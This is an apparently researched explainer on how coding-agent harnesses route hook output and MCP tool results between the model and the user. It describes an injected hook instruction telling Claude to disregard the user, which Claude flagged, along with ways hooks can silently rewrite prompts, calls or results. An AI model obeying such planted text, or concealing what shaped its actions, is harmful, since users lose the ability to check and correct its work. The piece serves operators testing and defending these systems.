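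Software that translates hook outputs between harnesses can rename fields, but it can't deliver a message when the target harness has no field for it. The *Capability Matrix* project maps a denial's `reason` to `agent_message` on most Cursor permission events, but has to drop it on `beforeSubmitPrompt`, where Cursor has no field for messages to the model. It also drops messages for the user when the target is Claude Code, even though Claude Code has `systemMessage` for that purpose.

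### Hooks that replace what the model receives

In several harnesses, a hook can replace part of the conversation as well as add a message to it. The user and the model may then see different versions of the same event.

When a `PostToolUse` hook in Codex returns `decision: "block"`, Codex replaces the command's result with the hook's feedback before passing it to the model. The hook can't undo the command itself. If a test run printed two hundred lines and the hook returned "tests were skipped", the model would get only those three words. An operator who only wants to add a warning can use `additionalContext` instead.

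Copilot offers more of these replacements. A `postToolUse` hook can return a new tool result. A `subagentStop` hook can rewrite a subagent's report before the main agent receives it, for example to remove a password. If two hooks rewrite the same report, the second starts from the original text, and the main agent receives only the second hook's version. A formatting hook that runs second could therefore restore a password that the first hook removed.

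Copilot's `userPromptTransformed` event creates the largest difference between what the user sees and what the model receives. A hook on it can rewrite the prompt sent to the model, while the timeline still shows what the user typed. Copilot saves the rewritten version in the session's history and replays it to the model when the user resumes the session.

Cursor allows replacement more narrowly. Its `postToolUse` hooks can change the output of MCP tools, but not of its built-in tools.

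### When a product departs from its documentation

All of this assumes that the harnesses behave as their makers describe. Cursor users have reported several cases where Cursor did not. They reported that version 2.0.64 ignored both the user message and the agent message that a hook returned, and that in version 2.6.20 the context from a `postToolUse` hook appeared in the log but did not reach the model. Cursor's September documentation presents these fields as working but doesn't record fixes, so it doesn't show whether either fault remains.

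Hooks can also do more than the documentation says. A user reports in *preToolUse*, a post on Cursor's forum, that `additional_context` works in a `preToolUse` hook, although Cursor documents it only for other events. The user was building a product on this behaviour and asked whether Cursor supported it. The September reference still doesn't list the field for that event, so Cursor could stop supporting it there without contradicting anything it has published.

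Another forum post, *Inconsistent Hook Payload*, reports that in Cursor 3.13.25 the input to a `preToolUse` hook lacked `agent_message`, although the reference includes it. The chat still showed the user a title for the command, but a hook that compared the command with the agent's stated purpose would have had nothing to compare it with.

These are user reports, and a mistake in a user's script could cause some of the same symptoms. They are still plausible because the rules change quickly. According to GitHub's reference on 1 May 2026, Copilot didn't process the output of `sessionStart` hooks, and only hooks built with its SDK could replace a tool result. By late November, Copilot accepted context at session start, and ordinary scripts could replace tool results.

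Docker partly guards against outdated documentation with automated tests that compare the published table of events with the harness's configuration fields and JSON schema. The tests fail if a developer changes one without the others, but they wouldn't necessarily catch a message that never reaches the model.

### Testing the routes with random strings

An operator can find out where a hook's output goes by putting a different random string in each channel and searching for the strings afterward. Thirty-two random hexadecimal digits are enough, since the same string won't occur by accident and most text encodings leave letters and digits unchanged.

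1. Open a throwaway session and install a hook that generates new strings every time it runs. Have it record which string went into which channel, in a file outside the project.
2. Test conflicting channels in separate runs: plain stdout with exit code 0, then stderr with exit code 2, then each JSON field by itself. If all the fields go into one object, a single unsupported field can make Codex reject the hook's run.
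3. Type one more random string into the prompt. This is the control: if a search of the model request doesn't find it, the search is at fault.
4. Send a second prompt before drawing conclusions, because output from a background hook may arrive a turn late.
5. Search for every string on the screen, in the transcript and in the request that went to the model.

The record from the first step shows that the hook ran. Without it, a missing string might only mean that the harness never loaded the hook. VS Code's guide warns that seeing a hook file in the editor doesn't prove that its script ran. The record must be stored outside the project because an agent that opened it would receive all the strings as an ordinary tool result. Copilot's cloud sessions delete their files when a job ends, so a hook running there must send its record to a web address that the firewall allows.

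For hooks with long output, it helps to put one string at the beginning and another at the end. If only the first string appears, the harness has shortened the output.

The request is the hardest of the three places to inspect. Some harnesses can write it to a debug log, and in others the operator can route traffic through a proxy, a program that records what passes between the harness and the server. With Codex, one request from late in the session may be enough, because as of January 2026 Codex sent the whole list each time, apart from the encrypted items. If a harness refers back to earlier responses instead of resending the list, the operator has to search every request in the session.

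Even a complete capture of what leaves the user's machine may not match what the model receives, if the maker's server adds or removes material before calling the model. Cursor's client, for example, sends the user's prompt to Cursor's own backend.

Checking what the model received requires the request itself, because the transcript and the screen can both differ from it. In the reported Cursor 2.6.20 fault, the text was in a log but didn't reach the model. Copilot's prompt rewriting shows that the text on screen can also differ from what the model receives.

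A shortcut is to ask the model to quote whatever the hook sent. If the hook sent a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits and the model returns it exactly, that is good evidence that the model received it, because the chance of guessing the string is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The question must not contain the string, or the model could copy it from there.

A failure to quote the string proves much less. The text may never have arrived, or the model may have overlooked it in a long context or followed an instruction not to mention it. A model may also invent a plausible string when asked for one, which the operator can detect only by checking the record. Even a correct quotation doesn't show whether the string came from the channel under test or from a file that the agent read. The request shows the text, its position and anything the harness cut, but where a maker's server hides the final request,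 a correct quotation may be the best evidence an operator can get.

The results hold for one version, one event and one way of running the harness. Codex went from 0.148.0 in mid-August to 0.169.1 on 18 November, according to *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that collects release notes. Repeating the test by hand after every update would be tedious at that pace, so it makes sense to automate the search of requests and transcripts. A person still needs to check the screen now and then, at least for the warnings that users are supposed to act on.

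## How are ordinary tool results divided between the model and the interface?

A tool can return one payload for the model and another for the screen without any hook. Suppose a bank wants its account lookup tool to give the model a one-line balance and show the user a table of 200 transactions. The bank's server also uses an account token, a secret string that gives access to the account, which neither the model nor the screen should receive. The bank chooses which field of the result holds each item, but the harness decides where each field goes, and this varies between harnesses.

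### What MCP requires

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program that supplies tools is called a *server*. *Tools* (2026), from the protocol's 28 July revision, gives a tool result two fields for data. `content` is a list of items such as text, images, audio and links to files. `structuredContent` is a JSON value that software can use without interpreting prose. A result can also have a `_meta` field for metadata.

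An item in `content` can carry an *audience* annotation, which names the user, the assistant (the model) or both. The draft schema of the Model Context Protocol defines the annotation as optional information that a harness can use when deciding how to use or display the item. In one of the protocol's examples, an image has the audience `["user"]`, but a harness could still send it to the model without breaking any rule.

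While a tool runs, its server can also send progress notifications and log messages separately from the result. The table gives the rules for all six. In the specification, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Part | What the specification asks for | What it leaves to the harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `content` | The harness should pass errors from a tool's own work to the model | Who receives a successful result |
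| `structuredContent` | It must match the tool's output schema, if the tool has one; the server should repeat the data as text in `content` | Whether the model receives it, with or without `content` |
| `_meta` | Servers and harnesses must follow rules about key names | Who receives it; the schema's definition names nobody |
| Audience annotation | Nothing, since it is optional | Whether to act on it |
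| Progress notifications | The harness has to request them, and the server needn't send any | Whether and where to show them |
| Log messages | The server must not send any unless the harness sets a log level in the request | Whether and where to show them |

Log messages are on their way out. The July revision deprecated them, though they will stay in the specification for at least twelve months.

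The recommendation to repeat structured data as text exists for backwards compatibility with older harnesses, but it works against separating the model's data from the interface's. A bank that followed it would put all 200 transactions in `content`, the field most likely to reach the model. The protocol's own examples follow it inconsistently. A weather tool returns the same data in both fields, but a tool that lists users returns a sentence with their names and email addresses and puts their ID numbers only in `structuredContent`. A model that received only the sentence couldn't call another tool that requires a user's ID.

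### What harnesses do with the two fields

*Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from June 2026, examined the source code of 19 open-source MCP clients, the part of a harness that connects to servers. Ten sent the model only `content`. Four sent only `structuredContent` when it was present. Four sent both, so a dataset that the server had repeated as text in `content` would appear in the context twice. The last sent `content`, or `structuredContent` if `content` was empty.

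The fields sent to the model can differ even between two versions of one product. Microsoft's Agent Framework sent the model only `content` in its Python version and both fields in its .NET version. Moving an agent from Python to .NET would therefore change what the model receives, even if the tool stayed the same.

The server half of *Structured Content vs Content*, the companion survey, found that 18 of 22 servers avoided the problem by returning only `content`. Three returned both fields, and one defined an output schema in its code and then dropped it. The servers were chosen partly to show different approaches, so these counts don't estimate how common each practice is. The survey also shows that servers can lose data before it reaches the harness. For example, Tavily's search server receives relevance scores from its own search service but drops them when it flattens the results into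 titles, addresses and text.

Two of the clients are frameworks that give the structured data to the application but not to the model. Strands, a toolkit for building agents, sends the model `content` and keeps `structuredContent` in a separate field of the result, where hooks and other code can use it. Deep Agents, which uses the LangChain framework, puts `structuredContent` in LangChain's *artifact*, the part of a tool's output meant for the surrounding program. In either framework, a developer could draw the bank's table from the structured data while the model receives only the one-line balance.

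The division can also be accidental. In a post on Cursor's forum, *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, Beno (2026) tested the `content` and `structuredContent` fields with random strings. Cursor 3.14.7 gave the model only the string from `content`. When `content` was empty, the model received an empty result with no error, but the tool's card in the chat displayed the full structured data. Anyone reading the chat would reasonably assume that the model had received that data too.

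The pattern held over five runs and three models. A reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed that the empty result was unintended and suggested copying the data into `content`, but gave no date for a fix.

Beno also tested Claude Code 2.1.220, the Claude desktop app and Codex in the ChatGPT desktop app. All three gave the model `structuredContent` rather than `content` when a result had both. Server authors therefore face opposite rules in widely used products. According to Beno, MCP's core maintainers decided in May 2026 to defer a proposal to clarify the matter.

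### One result as two objects in Claude Code

A harness's built-in tools divide their results in a similar way. In Claude Code, the object a tool produces differs from the text the model receives, and an operator can access each through a separate hook event.

A `PostToolUse` hook receives the tool's structured object. In Anthropic's example of creating a file, this object contains the file's path and `type: "create"`. A `PostToolBatch` hook receives the serialized content that goes to the model. When Claude reads a file, this content includes line numbers that aren't in the file on disk.

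The difference can break a script. A hook that looks for lines starting with `API_KEY=`, to catch passwords and keys the agent has read, would work on the raw file. It would find nothing in the text from `PostToolBatch`, because every line there starts with a number.

Shell command output loses some structure before it reaches the model. The structured object for a successful command keeps stdout and stderr in separate fields. When a command fails, Claude generally gets the exit code followed by both streams mixed together in one block, so it may have to guess from the wording whether a line was a result or a warning.

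`PostToolBatch` is the better choice for an operator who wants to record what the model received, but `PostToolUse` is easier to use in a script that needs one particular value.

### Tools that return an interface

Some MCP tools come with an interactive component, such as a map, a chart or a shopping cart, which the harness displays inside the conversation. Under *MCP Apps*, the protocol's extension for this, the server supplies the component as a web page. The harness runs the page in a sandboxed frame with limited access to the rest of the application, then passes it the tool's arguments and result.

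The extension gives the two data fields clearer purposes than the core protocol does. The Model Context Protocol's overview of MCP Apps describes `content` as text for the model's context and `structuredContent` as data for the display, so that a server can supply a detailed display without filling the context. An unpublished preview of the protocol's documentation from March 2026 included a table stating that the model does not see `structuredContent`. The preview also warned that some harnesses include more of the result than the specification requires.

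As of November 2026, ChatGPT gives `content` and `structuredContent` to both the model and the component, according to OpenAI's *Reference* for ChatGPT components, which OpenAI introduced as the Apps SDK. Only `_meta` goes to the component alone, and ChatGPT leaves it out of the conversation transcript. A bank that followed the MCP Apps overview and put its transactions in `structuredContent` would send them to ChatGPT's model.

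Putting data in `_meta` doesn't keep it from the model if the same data is also in `structuredContent`. In OpenAI's example of a zoo tool, `structuredContent` holds a list of animals and `_meta` holds the same animals arranged by ID, so the model still receives every animal. The copy in `_meta` may be convenient for the component.

Once the component is on screen, the user can click and type in it without writing anything in the chat. The model learns about these actions only if the component reports them or the server includes them in a later tool result. MCP Apps gives the component three ways to act:

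- It can call a tool on the server. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* describes tools that only the component can call, which the harness leaves off the model's list of tools. Its example changes the quantity of an item in a shopping cart. The server then has the new quantity, but the model still has the old one.
- It can update the model's context with a description of what the user is viewing, such as the items in the cart and their total cost. This doesn't prompt the model to reply.
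- It can send a message that does prompt a reply. In the protocol's example, the component loads a long transcript into the context and then sends "Summarize the key points" with the role of user, although the user may only have pressed a button.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiUpdateModelContextRequest*, each context update overwrites the one before it. The harness typically waits for the next user message, then passes only the latest update to the model. If a user changed a shopping cart five times before sending another message, the model would receive one description of the cart's final state.

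ChatGPT supports the same methods and adds some of its own. For example, a component can supply a short description that ChatGPT gives to the model when the component loads, so the model doesn't repeat in words what the user can already see.

Developers sometimes have to enforce the separation themselves. *MCP Apps*, a guide from the chat interface company assistant-ui, explains how to do this in Vercel's AI SDK, a framework for building AI applications. The SDK's `splitMCPAppTools` function separates the tools the model may use from those meant only for the component. But assistant-ui's own toolkit ignores this distinction when it requests tools, so the developer must hide each component-only tool individually. If the developer forgets one, the model will have access to a tool that the server's author never meant it to call.

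### A balance, 200 transactions and a token

The bank has several reasons to separate its data. The first is to save space in the model's context. If each transaction takes 100 characters, the full list of 200 takes 20,000, while "Balance: £1,842.60" takes 18. A harness that sends the whole conversation with every request, as Codex did in January 2026, would send those 20,000 characters again each time the model called another tool.

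Privacy is another reason to keep data from the model. A list of payments can reveal a person's doctor, religion or debts, and if the model never receives those details, it can't copy them into a web search or an email. But in ChatGPT, the harness forwards `_meta` to the component, so the transactions still pass through OpenAI's systems without reaching the model.

The user also gets a better display. A table they can sort by date or amount is much easier to use than 200 lines of JSON, and the model doesn't need column widths or buttons.

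The obvious design puts the balance in `content` and the transactions in `structuredContent`. The table shows how that design would work given the behaviour reported between June and November 2026.

| Harness | What the model receives | Can it state the balance? | Can it look up a transaction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor, Gemini CLI, Strands | The balance | Yes | No |
| Claude Code, Codex | The transactions | Only if the bank also put the balance in the structured data | Yes |
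| ChatGPT, opencode | Both | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the model receives the long list that the bank wanted to keep from it, but not the one line that the bank wrote for it.

The bank could get closer to its aim by leaving the transactions out of the first result and having the component fetch them with a component-only tool after it loads. The Model Context Protocol recommends this method for large files because it keeps the data out of the model's context. The method works only in harnesses that support MCP Apps and enforce the restriction that only the component can call the tool. If the bank builds only for ChatGPT, it can put the transactions in `_meta` instead.

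The account token should never leave the bank's server. Putting it in `_meta` is unsafe because the component's code can read everything there, and a harness that passes on the whole result might also give the token to the model. The survey found that Google's `adk-python` framework converts the entire result without treating any field differently, which could well include `_meta`.

The server still needs some way to recognise the account in later calls. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision removed sessions, so servers now return an identifier that comes back as an ordinary argument in the next call. The model can make that call only if the identifier is in the text it receives. The bank can therefore give the model a random identifier that is useless by itself, and check the user's authorisation on every call.

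If the separation works as the bank intended, the model can answer "What's my balance?" It can also work out whether the balance would cover a £1,500 bill today, although it has no information about payments due to leave the account. It can't work out how much the user spent on food last month or whether a garage charged them twice. If the result mentioned only the balance, the model may have no indication that a table is on the screen.

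The user then looks at the table and asks, "What was the third row?" If the component has sent nothing to the model, the model can't see the rows and should say so, but it might invent a plausible payment instead. If the bank also gives the model a tool for listing transactions, the model could fetch them and pick the third. But the user may have sorted the table by amount, while the tool returns the newest first. The model would then describe a real payment that isn't the one in the user's third row, and neither of them would have an obvious reason to notice.

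The answer is better if the user clicks the row first. The component can add "Selected: row 3, 14 May, Northside Garage, £312.00" to the model's context, and the harness typically delivers it with the question. But if the user clicks the third row, then the seventh, and asks why they differ, the model receives only the seventh unless the component includes both in its latest update. An "Explain this payment" button would avoid the ambiguity, because the component could send the question and the details of the payment in one message.

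The component could also send the model the first ten rows in their current order and update them whenever they change. At 100 characters per row, that is about 1,000 characters. The model could then answer questions about the third row without a click, but the bank would give up some of the privacy it wanted.

Even without any of this, the bank can improve the line it writes for the model. A June 2026 preview of the Model Context Protocol's documentation advises server authors to state that a view was displayed and what it contains. The bank's tool could return "Balance: £1,842.60. The user can see a table of 200 transactions, but their details are not included here." The model still couldn't identify the third row, but it would have good reason to ask instead of guessing. The user needs similar information, since a table in a conversation looks like something the model can read too. A caption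 such as "The assistant can see only the rows you select" would correct that impression, provided the component sends the selected rows.

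## Does the model know that a text came from a hook, and does it tell the user?

Claude Code labels the text that a hook adds to the context, so Claude can usually tell that it came from a hook, not the user. The label doesn't identify the hook's author, and the text doesn't appear in the chat. Unless the operator sends the user a separate message, the user learns about the text only if Claude mentions it, and there is little evidence on how reliably Claude does.

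### How harnesses mark the text

According to Anthropic, the system reminder around a `UserPromptSubmit` hook's text starts with the hook's name. In *Hooks and the wrapper-authority problem*, Delgado describes asking Claude to quote one of these reminders in May 2026. The reminder began with "UserPromptSubmit hook additional context:".

The heading Delgado saw names only the event, so it doesn't show who wrote the hook. Claude Code combines hooks from the user's settings, the project's files, plugins and the organisation's managed policy. A note from a company's security team could look the same to Claude as one from a plugin the user installed yesterday, unless the text itself gives its origin.

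The user sees a slightly better label in one place, the dialog where a hook asks them to approve a tool call. The label is `[settings]`, `[skill]` or `[plugin:<name>]`. But `[settings]` covers every settings file, so it doesn't distinguish the user's own hook from a colleague's.

The error from a blocking `PreToolUse` hook gives Claude a better clue, because a command path such as `.claude/hooks/block-rm.sh` at least suggests that the hook belongs to the project.

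Untrusted text in a web page or a file can imitate an authorised source, so a label is useful only if other text can't be mistaken for it. Claude Code therefore replaces the opening angle bracket of any system-reminder tag inside `additionalContext` with a code, so that Claude receives the tag as ordinary characters.

This protects the boundaries of the reminder, but the text inside may still come from a stranger. Anthropic suggests using the field for information such as open issues and recent test results, and an issue can contain whatever someone typed into it. A hook's author can make the source of the text clearer by stating it before the text, for example "Title of an issue opened by an outside contributor:".

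In some sessions Claude Code also marks text that the user pasted into a prompt, with a line before and after it. This helps because a user who pastes an email containing instructions doesn't necessarily want them followed.

A few routes, including Claude Code's `initialUserMessage` and Copilot's prompt rewriting, put hook text where someone else's words would normally be. A model that receives a rewritten prompt with no note about the change can't distinguish the hook's words from the user's.

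### Recognising the source without acting on the text

A model can identify hook text correctly and still ignore it. Delgado, a developer, wrote a program called PreBrief that gave Claude relevant instructions through a `UserPromptSubmit` hook. For each prompt, PreBrief searched a library of instruction files and passed on the relevant passage. When the prompt was "fetch my last email", the passage contained the exact commands for doing so.

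The program's log recorded the search, and Claude could quote the passage when asked. Claude still opened the mail tool's help page first, tried a different mail connector, or made up parameters. Delgado added headings in capitals to demand obedience, but they made no measurable difference.

So the harness had marked the source and Claude could report it, but the text had little effect. Delgado wanted the text to have *authority*, the weight a model gives an instruction because of its source.

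### What authority the published rules give hook text

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes rules on authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that every instruction has a level, which the model uses to settle conflicts. Since September 2025 there have been five levels, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation.

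OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. thezvi compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

None of the five levels is for hooks or tool outputs. By default a tool output has no authority of its own, so an instruction inside a web page is only part of the page's content. In October 2025 OpenAI added that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

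Where hook text falls presumably depends on the kind of message the harness puts it in. Suppose a hook supplies the sentence "Nobody may change the files in `legacy/`" at the start of a session, and the user later asks the agent to tidy up that folder.

- If the harness sends the sentence as a developer message, it outranks the user's request, and the agent should leave the folder alone.
- If the sentence arrives as part of a user message, the two instructions have the same rank. The later one wins, but by thezvi's account the model should first check that the user means to lift the earlier restriction.
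- If it arrives as a tool output, it doesn't bind the agent, which could still respect it on the assumption that the user would want that.

The hook and its text are the same in all three cases. An operator who needs the restriction to hold should block the edits with a `PreToolUse` hook, since that works no matter how much authority the model gives the sentence.

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for Claude. thezvi describes the Model Spec as rules of action and the constitution as an appeal to character and virtue. If that is right, Claude has to rely more on judgment, and hook text is hard to judge because its author may be the user, the user's employer or the author of a plugin. The hooks reference is more immediately useful to an operator, since it describes `additionalContext` as a way to supply information about the environment or the operation that has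 just run.

### Why Anthropic recommends facts

Anthropic advises operators to phrase hook text as statements of fact, such as "The deployment target is production". Text that looks like a system command from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defences against *prompt injection* (hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads). Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context.

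For example, an operator could replace the rule "Never edit anything in `vendor/`" with "`vendor/` is read-only in this project". The sentence ought to be true, so it works best alongside a hook that blocks the edits. Claude then knows the reason in advance and gets an error if it tries to edit there anyway.

For instructions that never change, Anthropic recommends `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project conventions that Claude Code loads without running a script. Instructions in this file may not have much more authority than text from a hook. Delgado found that Claude Code introduced the file to Claude with a note that its contents might not be relevant to the task.

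Following this advice can make a hook harder for users to notice, because Claude may alert them to a clumsy command but act on a well-phrased fact without mentioning it. For example, Claude might read "The deployment target is production" and skip a database migration that the user expected, having seen nothing suspicious to report.

### Two sessions with deliberate instructions

Delgado ran two more tests on 4 May 2026, each in a single fresh session. In one, the hook asked Claude to include a nonsense word in its reply, and the user asked Claude to describe everything in its context. Claude quoted the reminder, included the word, and told the user that it was complying openly.

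In the other, the user asked for a list of the files in the current folder. The hook inserted instructions for Claude not to list any files, to reply with one fixed phrase, and to prioritize these instructions over the user's prompt. Claude listed the files and told the user that the inserted text followed a prompt-injection pattern.

Delgado concludes that Claude honours hook text that fits the user's request and rejects text that conflicts with it. That could be right, but two sessions are too few to establish it, and the conflict wasn't the only difference between them. The second hook also claimed to outrank the user, which is phrasing Anthropic warns about. Claude might have accepted the same restriction if the hook had stated it as a plain fact, or rejected the same wording even without a conflict.

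The explanation also doesn't fit PreBrief's original failure well. Opening a help page doesn't contradict a request to fetch an email, and Delgado doesn't report that Claude called the supplied commands an injection. Claude may just have been exploring an unfamiliar tool before using it, out of habit.

Claude's explanations are inconclusive. In the first session, it said that hook output counts as coming from the user. In the second, it said that legitimate system instructions don't arrive that way. If hook output did count as the user's, Claude had two conflicting requests from the same person, and it would have been reasonable to ask which one to follow.

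A better experiment would separately vary the phrasing of the hook text and whether it conflicts with the user's request. Four versions of the hook would be enough: a fact that fits the request, a fact that conflicts with it, a command that fits and a command that conflicts. An operator could run each version in twenty or more sessions, because with one session per condition we can't tell whether a result is consistent or due to chance. The operator could then repeat the sessions with the user typing the same words. A difference between the hook runs and the typed runs would measure the effect of the source.

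Larger studies show that models depart from their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behaviour, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It covered behaviour in general, so it didn't measure how often models confuse a hook with a user, and the models it tested are at least a year old. But OpenAI still acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 revision, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. An operator can use the published ranking to predict what a model is supposed to do with hook text, but needs to test what it actually does.

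### When the model acts on a reason the user can't read

Suppose a hook adds "A release freeze is in force until Monday", and the user asks Claude to deploy a small fix. Claude might reply, "I haven't deployed this, because a hook on this project reports a release freeze until Monday." The user can then check with whoever runs it, or point out that the freeze ended yesterday.

Claude might instead write, "I'd suggest waiting until Monday to deploy." This fits everything in its context, but it looks like Claude's own opinion. The user could argue with it without learning that the obstacle is a line of text from a script.

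OpenAI's latest rules address a similar problem with personal information. In an example that thezvi quotes, the user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model finds an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. In the good response, the model tells the user what it found and asks whether to add a note to the order. In the bad responses, it either ignores the allergy or adds the note without asking. thezvi agrees with the principle behind the example.

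Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another example from the same revision, in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows those assumptions and lets the person correct them.

These examples concern facts about the user, but the reason for mentioning a fact about the project, such as a release freeze, is the same. The information changes the result, and the user may know that it is wrong. The guidance doesn't require a model to announce everything it uses. As thezvi describes it, the model should work context in silently or naturally where it can. If a hook supplies today's date with every prompt, the agent shouldn't begin every answer by acknowledging the date.

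### Should an operator be able to keep the text private?

Operators can have good reasons not to show users everything. A hook may supply details of a security incident, or information about a customer that the agent needs and the user isn't entitled to read. If a hook describes what a fraud check looks for, showing users the text would help people avoid the check. Companies may also have spent months writing instructions they don't want competitors to copy.

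Under the 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into specific categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer. So a model should ordinarily follow a developer's request for privacy.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the hook's text changes what the agent does. The user may be approving the agent's actions and answering for the results, and can't do either properly without knowing the reasons for those actions. Users can also catch mistakes that the model can't. If a broken script or malicious plugin inserts a false notice of a release freeze, the user may be the only one who knows that no freeze exists.

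These interests conflict less than they appear to, because a model can keep an instruction's wording private and still admit that the instruction exists. From "I have an instruction that prevents me from deploying, and I can't share its details", the user learns that the refusal comes from the configuration and that rephrasing the request won't help, but learns nothing about a security incident. This seems the best default for an agent with confidential context, except when admitting that a restriction exists would itself give something away, such as an investigation into the user.

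The September 2025 revision of OpenAI's published rules clarified the confidentiality of system and developer messages in two sections, "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together". The October 2026 revision makes honesty and transparency one of the five values. On a plain reading, a model asked whether it has received hidden text could decline to repeat the text, but would break the rules by denying that it had received any.

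That protection applies to messages from the system or the developer. If a harness delivers hook text as a tool output, the operator can't assume that the model will treat it as confidential.

Operators shouldn't rely on hook text staying secret in Claude Code, so they shouldn't put passwords or other secrets in it. Claude repeated the hook's text in Delgado's first session when the prompt asked for everything in its context. The text is also in the saved transcript, and any user can type `/hooks` to list the configured hooks, where each one came from and the command it runs. The menu doesn't show what a script returned, so a user may still need the transcript to learn what Claude received.

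Even if Claude honestly tells the user about a hook, the user may not see what it wrote. A `MessageDisplay` hook can replace Claude's words on the screen while the model's context and the transcript keep the original. Anthropic suggests this for removing internal hostnames from replies, among other uses. If Claude wrote that a hook had forbidden changes to a particular server, the display hook might remove the server's name, or the whole sentence if its filter was too broad. Claude would not know about the change and would continue as though the user had read the explanation. Verbose mode shows the original text.

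An operator who wants the user to know about a piece of context can also send it through `systemMessage`. If that would produce too many notices, it may help to state in the text itself that the user hasn't seen it, as in "A release freeze is in force until Monday. The user has not seen this message." This wording follows Anthropic's advice on phrasing and gives Claude a reason to explain the freeze if it affects the task. Its effect would be easy to test by running the deployment request with and without the second sentence and counting how often Claude mentions the hook.

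## What does the model not see of its own actions?

The model's context contains the tool calls it issued and the results the harness returned, but both can differ from what happened. A hook can change a call before it runs or replace its result afterwards. Another program can alter a file the model has just written, and a result can arrive late or not at all. In a long session, compaction also removes part of the earlier context.

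The model can sometimes detect a mismatch between what it requested and what happened, for example when a result names a different file from the one in its request. Often it can't, and then its report to the user will be wrong even if it accurately repeats what is in its context.

### Calls that a hook changes

In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook can return `updatedInput`, a field that replaces a tool call's arguments before the tool runs. An operator might use it to keep an agent's files inside one folder. The hook can require the user's approval for the changed call or let it run without approval.

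When a hook changes a tool call's input, Claude Code doesn't appear to tell the model unless the hook does, which it can do in a separate note using `additionalContext`. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, as of May 2026, describes a similar case, in which an application uses a callback to get a person's approval. The application can alter the call before allowing it, and Claude "isn't told you changed anything". In Anthropic's example, the callback replaces `/tmp` with `/tmp/sandbox` in shell commands. The quoted statement is about the callback, but a hook changes the input in much the same way.

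A hook's author can easily put a note for Claude in the wrong field. Claude receives `permissionDecisionReason` when the hook denies a call, but when the hook allows the call, Anthropic's harness sends that text only to the debug log.

If a hook changes a tool call without a note to the model, the model can learn of the change only from the tool's result. In an example from Anthropic, a hook adds `/sandbox` to the path of every file that Claude writes. The result includes the new path, so Claude could notice the change. But a shell command such as `cp`, which copies a file, prints nothing when it succeeds, so Claude could not tell from the result that a hook had redirected the copy.

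In auto mode, however, Claude sometimes learns that a hook changed its call. Anthropic's server reviews the call as Claude wrote it, so when a hook changes the input without also returning a permission decision, Claude Code can refuse to run the new version. In terminal and VS Code sessions that connect directly to Anthropic, Claude learns from the refusal that a hook changed the input after the review. Claude can then request the changed call itself, and if it repeats the changed input exactly, the hook can't alter it again. Even in these sessions, a shell-command hook from a settings file can usually change shell commands and file edits without triggering the refusal, so Claude usually doesn't learn about the most common kinds of rewrite.

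Hooks can also answer the multiple-choice questions that Claude asks the user through its `AskUserQuestion` tool, by supplying the answer in `updatedInput`. Anthropic intends this for applications that collect the answer in their own interface. But if a script answered "Which framework?" with "React" as a default, Claude would receive an answer that no person had given, and it might later tell the user that they chose React.

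Sometimes a hook's change to a tool call fails without notice, and the model has an accurate record of the call but the operator does not. In *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a user of Cursor 3.12.10 reports that the editor applied a hook's changes to shell commands but ignored them for file writes. A reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed the fault. An operator who used a hook to remove passwords before the agent wrote a file would have wrongly believed that the file contained none.

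### Results that a hook replaces

A `PostToolUse` hook can return `updatedToolOutput`, which Claude then receives instead of the tool's result. Anthropic warns that this field changes only what Claude sees. The tool has already run by then, so the hook can't undo its file writes or network requests.

Operators have good reasons to filter tool output with hooks, such as keeping passwords or personal details out of the context, but Anthropic warns that removing error details can lead Claude to proceed on a false assumption. Suppose a script imports 500 customer records, skips 40 with invalid addresses, and exits with code 0 because it doesn't classify bad records as errors. For each skipped record, it prints a line containing the customer's email address. A hook that deletes every line containing an email address would leave only "Import finished". Claude could then tell the user that all the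 records were in the database, or delete the source file as no longer needed.

A better hook would replace each address with "[email removed]" and keep the rest of the line. This takes a more careful script, and a mistake in the pattern could let an address through. The marker also shows the model that the hook edited the result.

When a hook replaces the output of one of Claude Code's built-in tools, the replacement must have the same structure as the original. If the hook returns plain text in place of the shell tool's structured object, Claude Code ignores it and gives Claude the original output, including any password the hook was supposed to remove. Claude Code doesn't check the structure of replacements for MCP tools.

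`PostToolUse` hooks run only after a tool succeeds, and Anthropic doesn't list `PostToolUseFailure` among the events that can rewrite content. An operator therefore can't rely on these hooks to remove a password from a failed command's error message.

### Changes that no tool result reports

A hook tied to Claude's file-editing tools, like the formatter in the earlier example, does not run when a shell command or another editor changes a file.

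Claude Code's `FileChanged` event covers those cases because it fires when a chosen file changes on disk, whatever changed it. But it has no output field that reaches the model. Its `systemMessage` appears as a brief notification in the user's terminal, and its stderr also goes only to the user. Anthropic's example is a hook that converts the line endings in `data.csv`. If Claude appends a line with Windows line endings, the hook converts them on disk, but Claude's context still has the old version.

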